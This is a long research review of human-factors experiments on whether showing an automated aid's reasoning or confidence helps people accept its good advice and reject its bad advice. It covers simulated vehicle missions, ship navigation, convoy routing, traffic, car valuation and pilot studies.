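The students therefore adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. On "highly confident" missions they were right about 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have scored by accepting all the advice. The shortfall came from the low display, since they were right on about 86% of these missions with it and 90% with the high display. Someone with the best possible bias would have accepted 98% of the correct advice and rejected only 37% of the incorrect advice, getting about 92% of the missions right. The students' caution would make sense if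 accepting bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

Even perfect use of the labels would have improved accuracy only slightly. For a person with a d′ of 1.85, the theory predicts a maximum accuracy of about 86% without labels and just under 88% with them. The labels identify the riskier half of the missions, but most of the advice in that half is still correct, so a student has to work out which recommendations to reject.

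Confidence labels can be more useful when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice forming on their aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Many pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, which was a good policy on average. It would not have been in the UV task, where even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not.

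### Explaining the aid beforehand

A designer can also explain how an aid works before anyone uses it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested such explanations in one experiment and confidence estimates in another. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid colliding with another. They had learned two navigation rules, one of which generally meant turning right to pass behind the other ship. An automated aid then recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and sometimes its best advice was to turn left, against the rule.

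In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid used the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the manoeuvre and the navigation rules, but they did not learn the formula. The aid recommended a turn in 32 scenarios and was right in 28. The researchers compared the results with those of a 2020 study by Wickens and colleagues, in which the aid did not use the navigation rules.

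Students who received the explanation accepted 72% of correct advice to turn, compared with 66% in the earlier study. They accepted 61% of correct advice to turn left, up from 48%, and 68% of wrong advice, down from 85%. The researchers suggest that students were more willing to break the rule when they knew the aid had already taken it into account.

This is weak evidence that the explanation itself helped. The experiment had no group that used the same aid without the explanation, so the improvement could have come from the change to the aid or from differences between the two groups of students. The earlier results are also uncertain, because the introduction to the 2025 paper gives different acceptance rates for the same 2020 study, 71% overall and 63% for left turns. If those are the right figures, acceptance hardly changed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the ships passed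 each other at a safer distance. It reports an improvement in the results section for the first experiment, but says in the general discussion that the distances were equivalent to those in the earlier study.

The students were also poor at picking out errors. They accepted 72% of correct advice and 68% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.1, although this estimate rests on just four wrong recommendations per student. A person can understand what an aid takes into account and still be unable to tell when it is wrong about a particular case.

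Every student in the UV experiments also learned in advance which factors the recommender uses and how it makes mistakes. They had this knowledge in both conditions, so it cannot explain why they did better with the high display than with the low one.

### Confidence estimates in ship navigation

The second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues had a proper comparison group. All 56 students learned which factors the aid used, but only half saw a percentage showing its confidence in each recommendation. This time the aid was right on 24 of its 32 recommendations to turn, and it made more mistakes when the better direction was harder to judge.

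| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

The percentages made no significant difference to how often students accepted advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. Students who saw them accepted 76% of correct advice to turn, compared with 75% in the other group, and 61% of wrong advice, compared with 51%. Accepting more wrong advice would be harmful, but the estimate of that difference is very imprecise. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight points to a rise of 26.

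The confidence percentages understated how much the aid's reliability varied. Its advice was always right on the easiest problems and right little more than half the time on the hardest, but the confidence shown changed by no more than 15 points. More accurate percentages would have given students a stronger reason to treat easy and hard problems differently, but they might not have been enough, since the UV labels were accurate and did not help overall.

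Across both groups, students accepted 81% of the advice on easy problems and 64% on hard ones. The researchers had expected people to rely on the aid more when a problem was hard. They think students instead noticed the aid's mistakes on those problems and trusted it less. If students could pick up this pattern from experience, they would have learned little from a percentage that reflected it.

### Warning people when their trust is inappropriate

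Some systems intervene only when someone trusts an aid too much or too little, instead of giving everyone more information about it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an earlier system that detected both problems and gave the person a cue. In that work, over-trust meant wrongly believing that the machine would do the task better, and under-trust meant wrongly believing that it would do worse. The cues improved trust and team performance. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* argues that few researchers had studied such interventions, because most had tried to keep trust appropriate by displaying information continuously.

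Tatasciore and Loft combined the two approaches in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*. Participants did the UV task with both the low and the high display, and some also got feedback about their trust. If their trust was inappropriate, they received a message instructing them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully.

The high display again improved accuracy, shortened decision times, reduced workload and raised ratings of trust and usability. The feedback did not make people's use of the advice more accurate or increase the display's benefit.

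The reminder to check did not help, although it should have if people missed errors mainly because they had become careless. This is some evidence that many of the errors left uncaught with the high display have another cause, such as a storm that both the person and the recommender overlooked. But the evidence is indirect, because people can read a reminder and carry on as before.

The message was also a general request for more care and did not identify anything to look at. A list of the factors missing from the calculation would be more specific, but a recommender that could reliably identify those factors could include them in the calculation. The list would therefore have to come from a separate check or from the person.

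## Chosen displays, attention, stakes and competing tasks

Telling people to check more carefully did not help. In their two 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the idea that people might read a recommender's reasoning more closely if they ask for it than if it is already on the screen. They call this adaptable transparency. Students asked for the high-transparency display on about two missions in five, mostly when a mission looked hard. Having the choice did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

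### How often people asked for the display

In the first experiment, students previewed the map, rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10, and then picked the low or high display before seeing the advice. In the second experiment, each mission in the choice block began with the low display, and students could click at any time to bring up the high one. Each student could choose the display on 50 missions and had a fixed display on another 100.

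| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which students chose the high display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 (16%) | 21 (24%) |
| Students who always chose it | 4 (5%) | 12 (14%) |

These rates are low given that the fuller display's only drawback was the effort of reading it. In real operations, it might also clutter the screen or take time to load. The researchers left out both drawbacks because students in a pilot study were already more reluctant to ask for the display than expected. Students who never asked for it only partly explain the low rates. Those who used both displays still chose the fuller one on only about 43% of their missions in the first experiment and 47% in the second.

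Students asked for the high display mainly because of difficulty. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of missions on which they then chose the high display at 5.54 on average, compared with 3.86 for the others (d = 1.03). The second experiment did not collect difficulty ratings, but 63% of the students who chose the high display at least once said afterwards that they did so because of difficulty, such as when several environmental factors lay on the vehicles' paths or the weights were harder to combine.

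Tatasciore and colleagues know of only one earlier study of this kind of choice, by Vered and colleagues (2020). Participants who could choose asked for the fuller information on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than those who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and they were about as accurate. Skipping a compulsory sequence would save time in any case, so the study does not show that choosing a display is better than having it there from the start.

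### What the choice did to accuracy

In the first experiment, students who could choose their display had a hit rate of 91%, compared with 88% for the fixed low display and 92% for the fixed high one. Their bias toward accepting advice (c = −0.42) and their correct rejection rate also fell between those of the other two groups. Neither the correct rejection rate nor sensitivity differed reliably across the three conditions.

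The second experiment had similar results. Hits were higher than with the low display when students had a choice (d = 0.25) and when the high display was fixed (d = 0.46). In the last block, students with the fixed high display had better sensitivity than those with the fixed low display, and students with a choice did not differ significantly from either group.

Letting students choose when to see the high display therefore had much the same effect as always showing it, but smaller. It produced about three-quarters of the gain in hits in the first experiment and about half in the second, although students saw the high display on only two missions in five. They may have asked for it where it helped more than usual, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. There was no sign that students rejected more of the bad advice, as they should have if asking for the display had led them to check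 the advice more thoroughly.

Letting students choose when to see the high display would have had a hard time beating a display that was always on. Suppose the always-on display adds five correct decisions per 100 missions, and students given the choice ask for it on 40. If the display helped only on those 40 missions, giving students the choice would also add five. It would add more only if students used the display more effectively after asking for it, or if seeing the display would have made their decisions worse on the other 60.

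The comparison with the low display is inconclusive for a different reason. The researchers planned their sample size around an effect of d = 0.43 from a display shown on every mission. If the display has the same effect per mission but appears on only 39% of them, the expected effect falls to about 0.17. An experiment with 73 students has about a 30% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Having to choose may also increase workload. In the first experiment, students rated their workload higher after the choice block than after the fixed block, even though the choice block was half as long. In the second experiment, where students rated their workload after every mission, there was no reliable difference. They trusted the recommender slightly more with a choice than with the low display (d = 0.24), and about as much as with the fixed high display.

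### Why asking may not lead to closer reading

The researchers reasoned from theories of supervisory monitoring that a student who asks for the calculations presumably expects them to be useful and so should process them thoroughly.

The weakness in this argument is that students who ask for the graphs may already have been interested in them. A student who would request the graphs on a hard mission would probably also study them if they were already on screen, and ignore them on an easy mission. Giving that student a choice would remove some unused graphs from the easy missions and change nothing on the hard ones. A choice improves checking only if asking for the graphs makes people read them more carefully, and the theories do not imply that it does.

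The UV task also provides little evidence that people read the graphs much more closely when they need them more. When Gegoff and colleagues removed the recommendations, students' judgements of whether the displayed information was accurate improved by only about one percentage point.

Students may also have asked for displays on the wrong missions, since a mission can look hard even when the recommender gets it right. In the first experiment, students chose a display before they saw the advice, so surprise at Plan A could not have prompted their choice. In the second, a student could solve the mission by hand, notice that Plan A differed, and then open the graphs to find where the two answers diverged. That would be an especially good time to ask, but the published results do not separate these requests from those made as soon as a mission appeared.

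Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that students may have misjudged the difficulty of missions or their own ability, and so asked for the display less often than they should have. They propose showing people a difficulty score, perhaps based on each person's past performance. However, they hesitate to conclude that students asked too rarely, because they could not tell whether the display helped on the missions where students chose it.

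### The problem with comparing chosen and unchosen missions

Students tended to choose the high display for harder missions, so comparing accuracy with and without it can make a helpful display look harmful, as these invented figures show.

| | Easy missions | Hard missions |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the low display | 92% | 72% |
| Right with the high display | 94% | 82% |

The high display helps on both kinds of mission. But a student who uses it only for hard missions will be right on 82% of missions with the high display and 92% with the low one, so the high display will seem to have lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

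Difficulty can also change how willing people are to accept advice, whatever the display. In the ship-navigation experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, students followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more mistakes. A higher rejection rate on missions where students chose the high display would therefore not show that they had checked the graphs more carefully. Students who always or never chose that display also complicate the comparison, because they contribute missions to only one side of it and may differ from the others in skill or effort.

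Researchers could avoid these problems by refusing some requests at random. Comparing granted requests with refused ones would show the display's effect on missions where people want it. To test whether asking itself matters, researchers could have people state which display they want on every mission, then sometimes supply the high display without giving them control over it.

Researchers could answer part of the question with existing data. Students in the first 2025 experiment also rated difficulty in the fixed block, where the experimenters chose the display. Comparing the two displays on missions students rated as hard would show whether the fuller one helps most where students tend to ask for it.

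### Attention control

Some people may not benefit from the fuller display even when they try to use it. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, a 2025 paper by Gegoff, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, examined differences in attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and disengage from distracting or less relevant information. Participants did the UV task using recommendations with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency helped people with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but it did not help people with lower attention control.

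Checking the graphs against the map takes concentration, so the extra panel may give someone who is easily distracted more to sort through. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since graphs that save people some work might help most when they find it hard to concentrate.

The averages in the other experiments don't show how much the effect varied from person to person. An average gain of five correct decisions per 100 missions could mean that everyone gained about five, or that half of the people gained ten and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, a designer who relied on the average would give many people a display that didn't help them.

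The finding does not prove that attention control makes the difference, because researchers can randomly assign people to displays but not to levels of attention control. People who are better at controlling their attention also tend to reason better in general, and either ability could help them use the graphs. Training people to ignore distractions might not help if the obstacle is working out what an error in the graphs implies for the choice of vehicle.

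The paper suggests that the result could inform display design and the selection and training of operators. A simpler display seems the easiest of these to test. If the difficulty is finding the relevant information, marking the factors on each path more clearly should especially help people with lower attention control.

Differences in attention control might also help explain why some students never asked for the high display. If they had found the graphs unhelpful, skipping the display was sensible. The 2025 choice experiments did not measure attention control, so they cannot show whether the students who avoided the display had the least to gain from it.

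### When more depends on the decision

In the paid-calculator experiment by Loft and colleagues, higher stakes led people to check more and reject more of the incorrect advice. Higher stakes also increased the workload people reported, which Loft and colleagues consider acceptable because people caught more errors.

The first of the 2025 choice experiments varied the stakes in the same way and found no such effect. Each mission had a blue label for low risk or a red label for high risk. Students knew that a wrong choice would reduce their bonus, particularly on a high-risk mission. They chose the high display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The stakes also had no reliable effect on hits, correct rejections, sensitivity, response bias or decision time.

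These results do not rule out a small effect. For display choice, they are compatible with high stakes causing anything from a very slight fall to a rise of about seven percentage points. The test of correct rejections was also imprecise. Each student saw 30 incorrect recommendations. If half of those came on high-risk missions, chance alone would give the average difference a margin of error of about four points.

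Tatasciore and colleagues think it unlikely that the students felt little was at stake, because the same kind of incentive had worked for Loft and colleagues.

A better explanation may be that checking cost money in one experiment, while the high display was free in the other. People who have to pay for a check have reason to save it for decisions where a mistake would cost more. With the free display, students who found the graphs useful and easy to read had reason to open them on every mission, and those who found them useless had no reason to open them even when the stakes were high, so the stakes should affect only students who thought the graphs were of some use but not always worth the effort.

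When a decision is important, people may also prefer a calculator to the high display because it lets them work out the answer for themselves. The high display shows the recommender's own calculation, which will leave out a storm if the recommender has missed it. But this preference cannot fully explain the 2025 result. Students who distrusted the graphs could still have solved the mission more carefully by hand when the stakes were high. They would then probably have taken longer or caught more errors, and there was no reliable sign of either.

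An experiment could test both explanations by offering the calculator and the high display together and varying the price of each. If price explains people's choices, charging for the display should make them save it for high-stakes missions. If people want an independent check, they should turn to the calculator when the stakes rise, even if both cost the same.

In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, people paid for fewer checks when the aid was more transparent, whereas high stakes had the opposite effect. This could be a problem for an organisation that wants its staff to verify important decisions independently, because seeing the aid's reasoning may make them feel less need to check.

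### Doing a second task at the same time

People who supervise real uninhabited vehicles (UVs) have to do several things at once, which the usual UV task doesn't require. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023), participants chose vehicles both with and without a second task, for which they had no automated help. The second task made their use of the recommender's advice less accurate, slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

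Greater transparency made participants' decisions about the advice more accurate when they had only the vehicles to deal with. When they also had the second task, it made them decide faster, trust the recommender more and become more inclined to agree with it. The researchers interpret this as people relying more on highly transparent automation when they have other demands on them.

This agreement is more worrying than that in the 2024 experiment, where better judgement of the advice could by itself have made c more negative. If busy participants' judgement did not improve, their stronger lean towards agreeing needs another explanation. The fuller display may have led them to trust the advice without comparing it with the map, which would also explain why they decided faster.

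However, only a direct comparison of the two effects could establish that the second task reduced the benefit. The 2024 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues also describes high transparency as having improved sensitivity in the earlier experiment, mainly by increasing hits. The display may therefore have helped busy participants, but by a smaller amount that was harder to detect. It did not protect them from the harm done by the second task, just as it did not offset the shorter time limit in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment.

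Checking less can be reasonable for someone doing two tasks, because time spent on the graphs is time away from the other task. If people used the time they saved to do better on the second task, their overall performance could have improved even though they were no better at judging the recommender's advice. If they did no better on either task, the only effects were faster decisions and readier acceptance of the advice.

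## Results from other tasks and from professional operators

In the UV experiments, the fuller display led people to accept more good advice but did not reliably change how much bad advice they rejected. In other tasks, people rejected far more bad advice when an automated agent gave its reasons for rerouting a military convoy, but less when a traffic adviser gave its reasons for changing route. Experiments with professional operators have mostly measured trust, checking or understanding, so it is unclear whether seeing the reasoning helps professionals catch more errors.

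*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two convoy experiments, and *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) reports the traffic study. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people searched for a hostile ship. The table compares these results with those of the students in the 2024 UV experiment who saw no confidence labels. Each cell gives the rate without the added reasoning, then the rate with it.

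| Task | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UV missions | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Convoy, threats shown on the current route only | 93% → 91% | 46% → 81% |
| Convoy, threats shown on both routes | 69% → 68% | 83% → 85% |
| Traffic routing | about 83% → 78% | about 66% → 41% |
| Hostile ships | about 89% → 90% | 32% → 26% |

The convoy percentages are calculated from the average number of mistakes per person. The traffic figures are estimates based on the overall rates and the approximate gaps between the two groups, assuming groups of equal size. For the hostile ships, the rate at which people accepted correct advice is calculated from how often they agreed with the aid overall and how often the aid was right.

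### A reason that people could check

In the convoy experiments, each participant supervised three vehicles moving through a simulated town. Over three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to leave the planned route, six of which were wrong. Icons on a map marked possible threats, and messages from a commander confirmed or denied activity in the area. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for hostile targets and answer the commander's questions.

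The first experiment had 60 participants, mostly of student age, in three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation to change route. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw both, plus how many hours earlier the agent had received the report.

People who were given a reason accepted an average of 1.14 of the six wrong suggestions, compared with 3.25 for people who weren't (p = 0.001). Both groups accepted correct suggestions about equally often. The average rates imply that d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.2 and c from about −0.8 to −0.2, so people given a reason were better at telling good advice from bad and less inclined to agree. In the UV task, by contrast, c became more negative.

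The reason probably helped by showing people what to check. Every group had enough information to route the convoy without the agent. Someone who reads that RoboLeader chose a route to avoid a bomb can check whether the commander has already declared the area clear. In the UV task, a person has a similar starting point when the agent miscalculates a storm, but not when it misses one.

The group without reasons also had a lot of room to improve. Six of its 20 members accepted every wrong suggestion. The instructions told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the current one, so agreeing must have looked harmless. The UV students already rejected most bad advice with the low-transparency display, which left fewer mistakes for the fuller display to prevent.

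The convoy result is also a counterexample to the finding that busy people with a fuller UV display mainly became more willing to agree. Wright's participants had other tasks to do and still caught more errors when they saw a reason. But they had an advantage, because once they acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they had accepted or rejected it.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain. People who saw it accepted 2.65 of the six wrong suggestions, significantly more than those who saw the reason alone (p = 0.016). The researchers had added the age to make people evaluate the information more actively, but they conclude that it created ambiguity and encouraged people to defer to the agent.

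Overload is a less convincing explanation, because people who saw the age of the reports did not report a higher workload. They may have lacked a rule for using it. A "+3" on a UV graph is wrong if the map shows "+8", but a four-hour-old report of a bomb may or may not still be true. Some people may have treated a recent report as grounds for believing the agent over the commander. The size of the setback is uncertain because each group had 20 people. The second experiment did find a difference in the same direction, but it was smaller and not significant.

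A designer who chose the message with the highest trust rating would have chosen the wrong one. On a scale from 12 to 84, trust averaged 54.4 in the group that saw only the reasons, which caught the most errors, 58.6 in the group that saw no reasons, and 61.6 in the group that saw both the reasons and the report's age. Only the difference between the two groups that saw reasons was significant.

Wright and colleagues also timed people's responses to wrong advice, and the UV papers do not report those times separately. Without a reason, people took an average of 8.0 seconds to accept a wrong suggestion and 7.5 to reject one. With a reason, they took 6.1 and 7.5 seconds. Neither difference was significant when the researchers compared each person's acceptances with their own rejections. If most people who accepted wrong advice had agreed without considering it, their acceptances should have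 been clearly faster. The times fit better with the explanation that people considered the advice and reached the wrong conclusion, though few people contributed to some of these comparisons.

### A reason that left out the important fact

The traffic study's design came from this convoy research, but its result was nearly the opposite. Ninety people recruited online solved 19 map problems. Each map showed an initial route, an alternative that a supposed AI recommended, and a warning label for a disruption such as an accident. The recommendation was right in 15 problems and wrong in the other four, where the disruption was not on the initial route and there was no need to leave it.

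Half of the participants also read an explanation that named the kind of disruption and the purpose of the detour, for example to avoid a traffic jam. The median participant followed one of the four wrong recommendations without explanations and two with them. People with explanations also accepted slightly less of the correct advice, so they had not just become more willing to accept advice. The estimated rates in the table imply that d′, a measure of how well people distinguished correct from wrong advice, fell from about 1.4 to 0.5.

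The explanation named the disruption but didn't give its location, which the person needed to know. "Snowfall" is equally believable whether the snow is on the route or two streets away. In the convoy task, the commander's messages could contradict the named threat, but here the person had to ignore the words and look at the map. This difference could explain the opposite results, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

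*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* offers related explanations. Interesting but unhelpful details may have distracted people from the map, or made the situation feel more real and so less in need of checking. People may also comply when given any justification, even an empty one. The experiment did not measure attention, so it cannot show which explanation is right. A version that named the blocked road would be a good test. If people still accepted more bad advice, the mere presence of a reason would be the more likely cause.

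The participants had no deadline, so time pressure cannot explain their mistakes. They also received no payment and no feedback. A UV student who trusts a misleading graph finds out a moment later that the choice was wrong, but the traffic participants could have misunderstood the explanations throughout without finding out. A bad display might therefore have done more harm than it would in regular use.

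Participants' questionnaire answers again suggested more caution than their behaviour did. Those who saw explanations said they were less willing to hand work over to an AI, but they followed more of its wrong advice. Nearly 88% of all participants said they had not trusted the AI blindly. Participants who expected the AI to be useful accepted more of its errors, but only if they saw explanations. The explanations may have given people who already favoured the system an excuse to follow it.

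### Tasks where a reason adds little

In the second convoy experiment, 60 new participants saw threats on both the current route and the suggested one. The agent's explanations were therefore longer, listing the events on each route and how the agent had weighed them. This made them more like the UV graphs than the first experiment's one-line reasons were.

This time the explanations made no significant difference to errors. On average, people accepted 1.00 of the six wrong suggestions without an explanation, 0.90 with one, and 1.50 when the explanation included the age of the reports. Every group made the right decision on about 74% of suggestions. People took roughly 1.7 seconds longer to decide when they had an explanation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

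When the map showed threats on the suggested route, people without explanations rejected 83% of bad advice, up from 46% in the first experiment, but accepted only 69% of good advice, down from 93%. Calculated from these average rates, d′ barely changed, from about 1.4 to 1.5, while c went from −0.8 to +0.2. Seeing the threats seems mostly to have made people suspicious of the route, rather than teaching them what the explanation contained. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants, but it shows that caution alone can greatly increase the number of errors people catch.

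In the second experiment, people with greater working memory capacity also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although capacity explained only 8% of the variation between people. This fits the UV finding that transparency helped people with better attention control.

In the hostile-ship task, 126 people recruited online moved a ship one step at a time and watched six other ships respond. One of the six was either hunting or shadowing them. After the fifth move, an aid highlighted the ship it rated most suspicious. Half of the participants also read a line of text with the evidence, such as that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

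People were right 75% of the time with the aid, which was itself right on 87% of trials, compared with about half the time in earlier unaided versions of the task. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time without the line of text and 74% with it, but neither this difference nor the one in accuracy was significant. Each person saw only about two wrong recommendations, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of 20 in how often people followed wrong advice. Trust did increase with the line of text, from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale.

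People seem to have read the text at least once, because they paused longer when it first appeared. The text may only have described what they could already see, since once they had picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time with or without it. The researchers also suggest that remembering the movements of six ships left people little capacity for reading.

Another obstacle in this task was that, unlike in the UV task, the aid's working often contained no mistake to find. About a quarter of all ship movements were random, and an innocent ship could look hostile if the participant happened to move in parallel with it. The aid would then count correctly but reach the wrong conclusion. Counts for the other five ships might have revealed a close second, but the text did not include them.

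### Explaining a machine-learning estimate

Unlike most of these recommenders, many machine-learning systems don't follow rules that a designer can display in full, so their explanations are approximations. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested one common kind of approximate explanation. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a trained model. About half also saw how strongly individual features of the car had influenced the model's answer.

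The researchers recorded people's answers before and after the advice, which the UV experiments do not do, so they could isolate the cases where the advice changed someone's mind. On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times in 12 and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. The advice did slightly more harm than good because the researchers had altered some of the car data until the model was right only half the time, no better than chance.

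Matschak and colleagues interpret their results to mean that explanations have opposing effects, one helpful and one harmful. People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more frequent harmful switches. Once the statistical model controlled for those attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches.

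The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. The published correlations imply that explanations added about 0.3 harmful switches and 0.1 helpful ones per 12 cars, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The estimates of the competing effects rely on a survey that people filled in after the task. People who had often followed the AI might then describe it as clear, competent and responsible for the result, which would produce similar correlations. Perceived transparency and trust were also so closely correlated (r = 0.77) that it is hard to estimate the effect of one with the other held constant.

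None of the UV experiments measured responsibility, so that idea is still worth testing. Researchers could tell some participants that they will have to justify each decision and see whether an explanation then reduces harmful switches.

### Airline pilots, ship navigators and Army aviators

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as ground operators who had to find landing sites quickly for several aircraft. An automated planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. The basic display showed only the recommendation and some facts about the site. A second display added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, and a third also showed the conditions behind that figure on the way, on the approach and at the runway.

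Pilots with the basic display looked up the weather broadcast or approach chart behind the recommendation 62–65% of the time, compared with 28–44% for pilots with either of the fuller displays (p = 0.015). The displayed probability seems to have caused the drop, because pilots checked about as often when it appeared without an explanation as when it appeared with one. The result is therefore closer to a test of confidence labels than of displayed reasoning.

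Pilots with the fuller displays cut their effort selectively. When the planner gave a high chance of success, they looked into other airports for only 37–38% of aircraft, compared with 74% with the basic display. When it gave a poor chance, they still looked for alternatives about three-quarters of the time. The theory of worthwhile checking predicts this pattern, which suggests that experienced operators use such figures to decide where to spend limited time.

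The abstract also says that pilots agreed with the planner more as transparency increased, but the paper's test found no significant effect (p > 0.10). Agreement was already high, between 73% and 95%. More importantly, the recommended airport was always the best available by the planner's calculations. A pilot who checked less could not end up accepting a worse option by that standard, so the experiment cannot show whether less checking would have let errors through.

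Even pilots who had seen the explanations did not necessarily learn how the planner worked. In an interview afterwards, one of them suggested a better way for it to make decisions, but he was essentially describing the method it already used.

In a 2024 experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations. Four displays showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Navigators understood the situation better with the fuller displays and did not report a higher workload. Heavy traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but not when navigators used the fuller displays.

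The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when it showed its reasoning, whereas the UV students decided faster with the fullest display. This could be because the navigators had to interpret what the system was doing, so extra reasoning gave them more to interpret, while the UV students had to do a small calculation and the display did much of it for them. Supervising a system also takes more than understanding it. The students to whom Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg explained a collision-avoidance aid still followed most of its wrong advice.

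In a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once while automation took over some of the work, or offered to. The transparent display added a panel showing the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in. According to the summary, this panel increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, which at first appears to show that transparency burdens professionals.

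The report's averages are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Aviators rated their workload at 61.0 out of 100 with the panel and 61.4 without it. According to the scoring rules under the table of averages, they multitasked and monitored the system better with the panel. The summary also states that aviators anticipated future events better without the panel, but their anticipation scores averaged 0.63 with it and 0.29 without it. Unless the table contains a mistake, the warning about workload needs better support.

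Unlike the UV graphs, the panel helped aviators see when the automation would take over a task, not whether a particular recommendation was correct. Vogl and colleagues did not measure how often aviators accepted right and wrong advice.

None of these three experiments compared professionals with novices, so the effect of expertise remains uncertain. An experienced pilot may need an explanation less, because he or she can notice a bad recommendation without one, but may also understand a technical explanation that would only distract a student. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same displays and the same mixture of good and bad advice. They would need a task that professionals know well but students can learn, which may be why most researchers have studied only one group.

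### Averages across many tasks

The general reviews are more favourable to transparency than the results in the table above. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* summarises two reviews, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) and van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), and a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023). All three found that showing an automated system's reasoning usually improved the joint performance of person and machine, especially when the person was responding to a recommendation. Displays that showed only a plan, without the reasons for it, generally did not help.

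The UV results show that joint performance can improve without people catching more errors. Averages can also hide disagreements between studies. Across the five comparisons in the table, rejection of bad advice rose by an unweighted average of about one percentage point, almost the same as in the UV experiment alone, but it rose by 35 points in one comparison and fell by 25 in another. A designer with a new display would learn more from asking whether its explanation points to a fact the operator can check independently, and then testing the display with advice that is sometimes wrong, than from this average.
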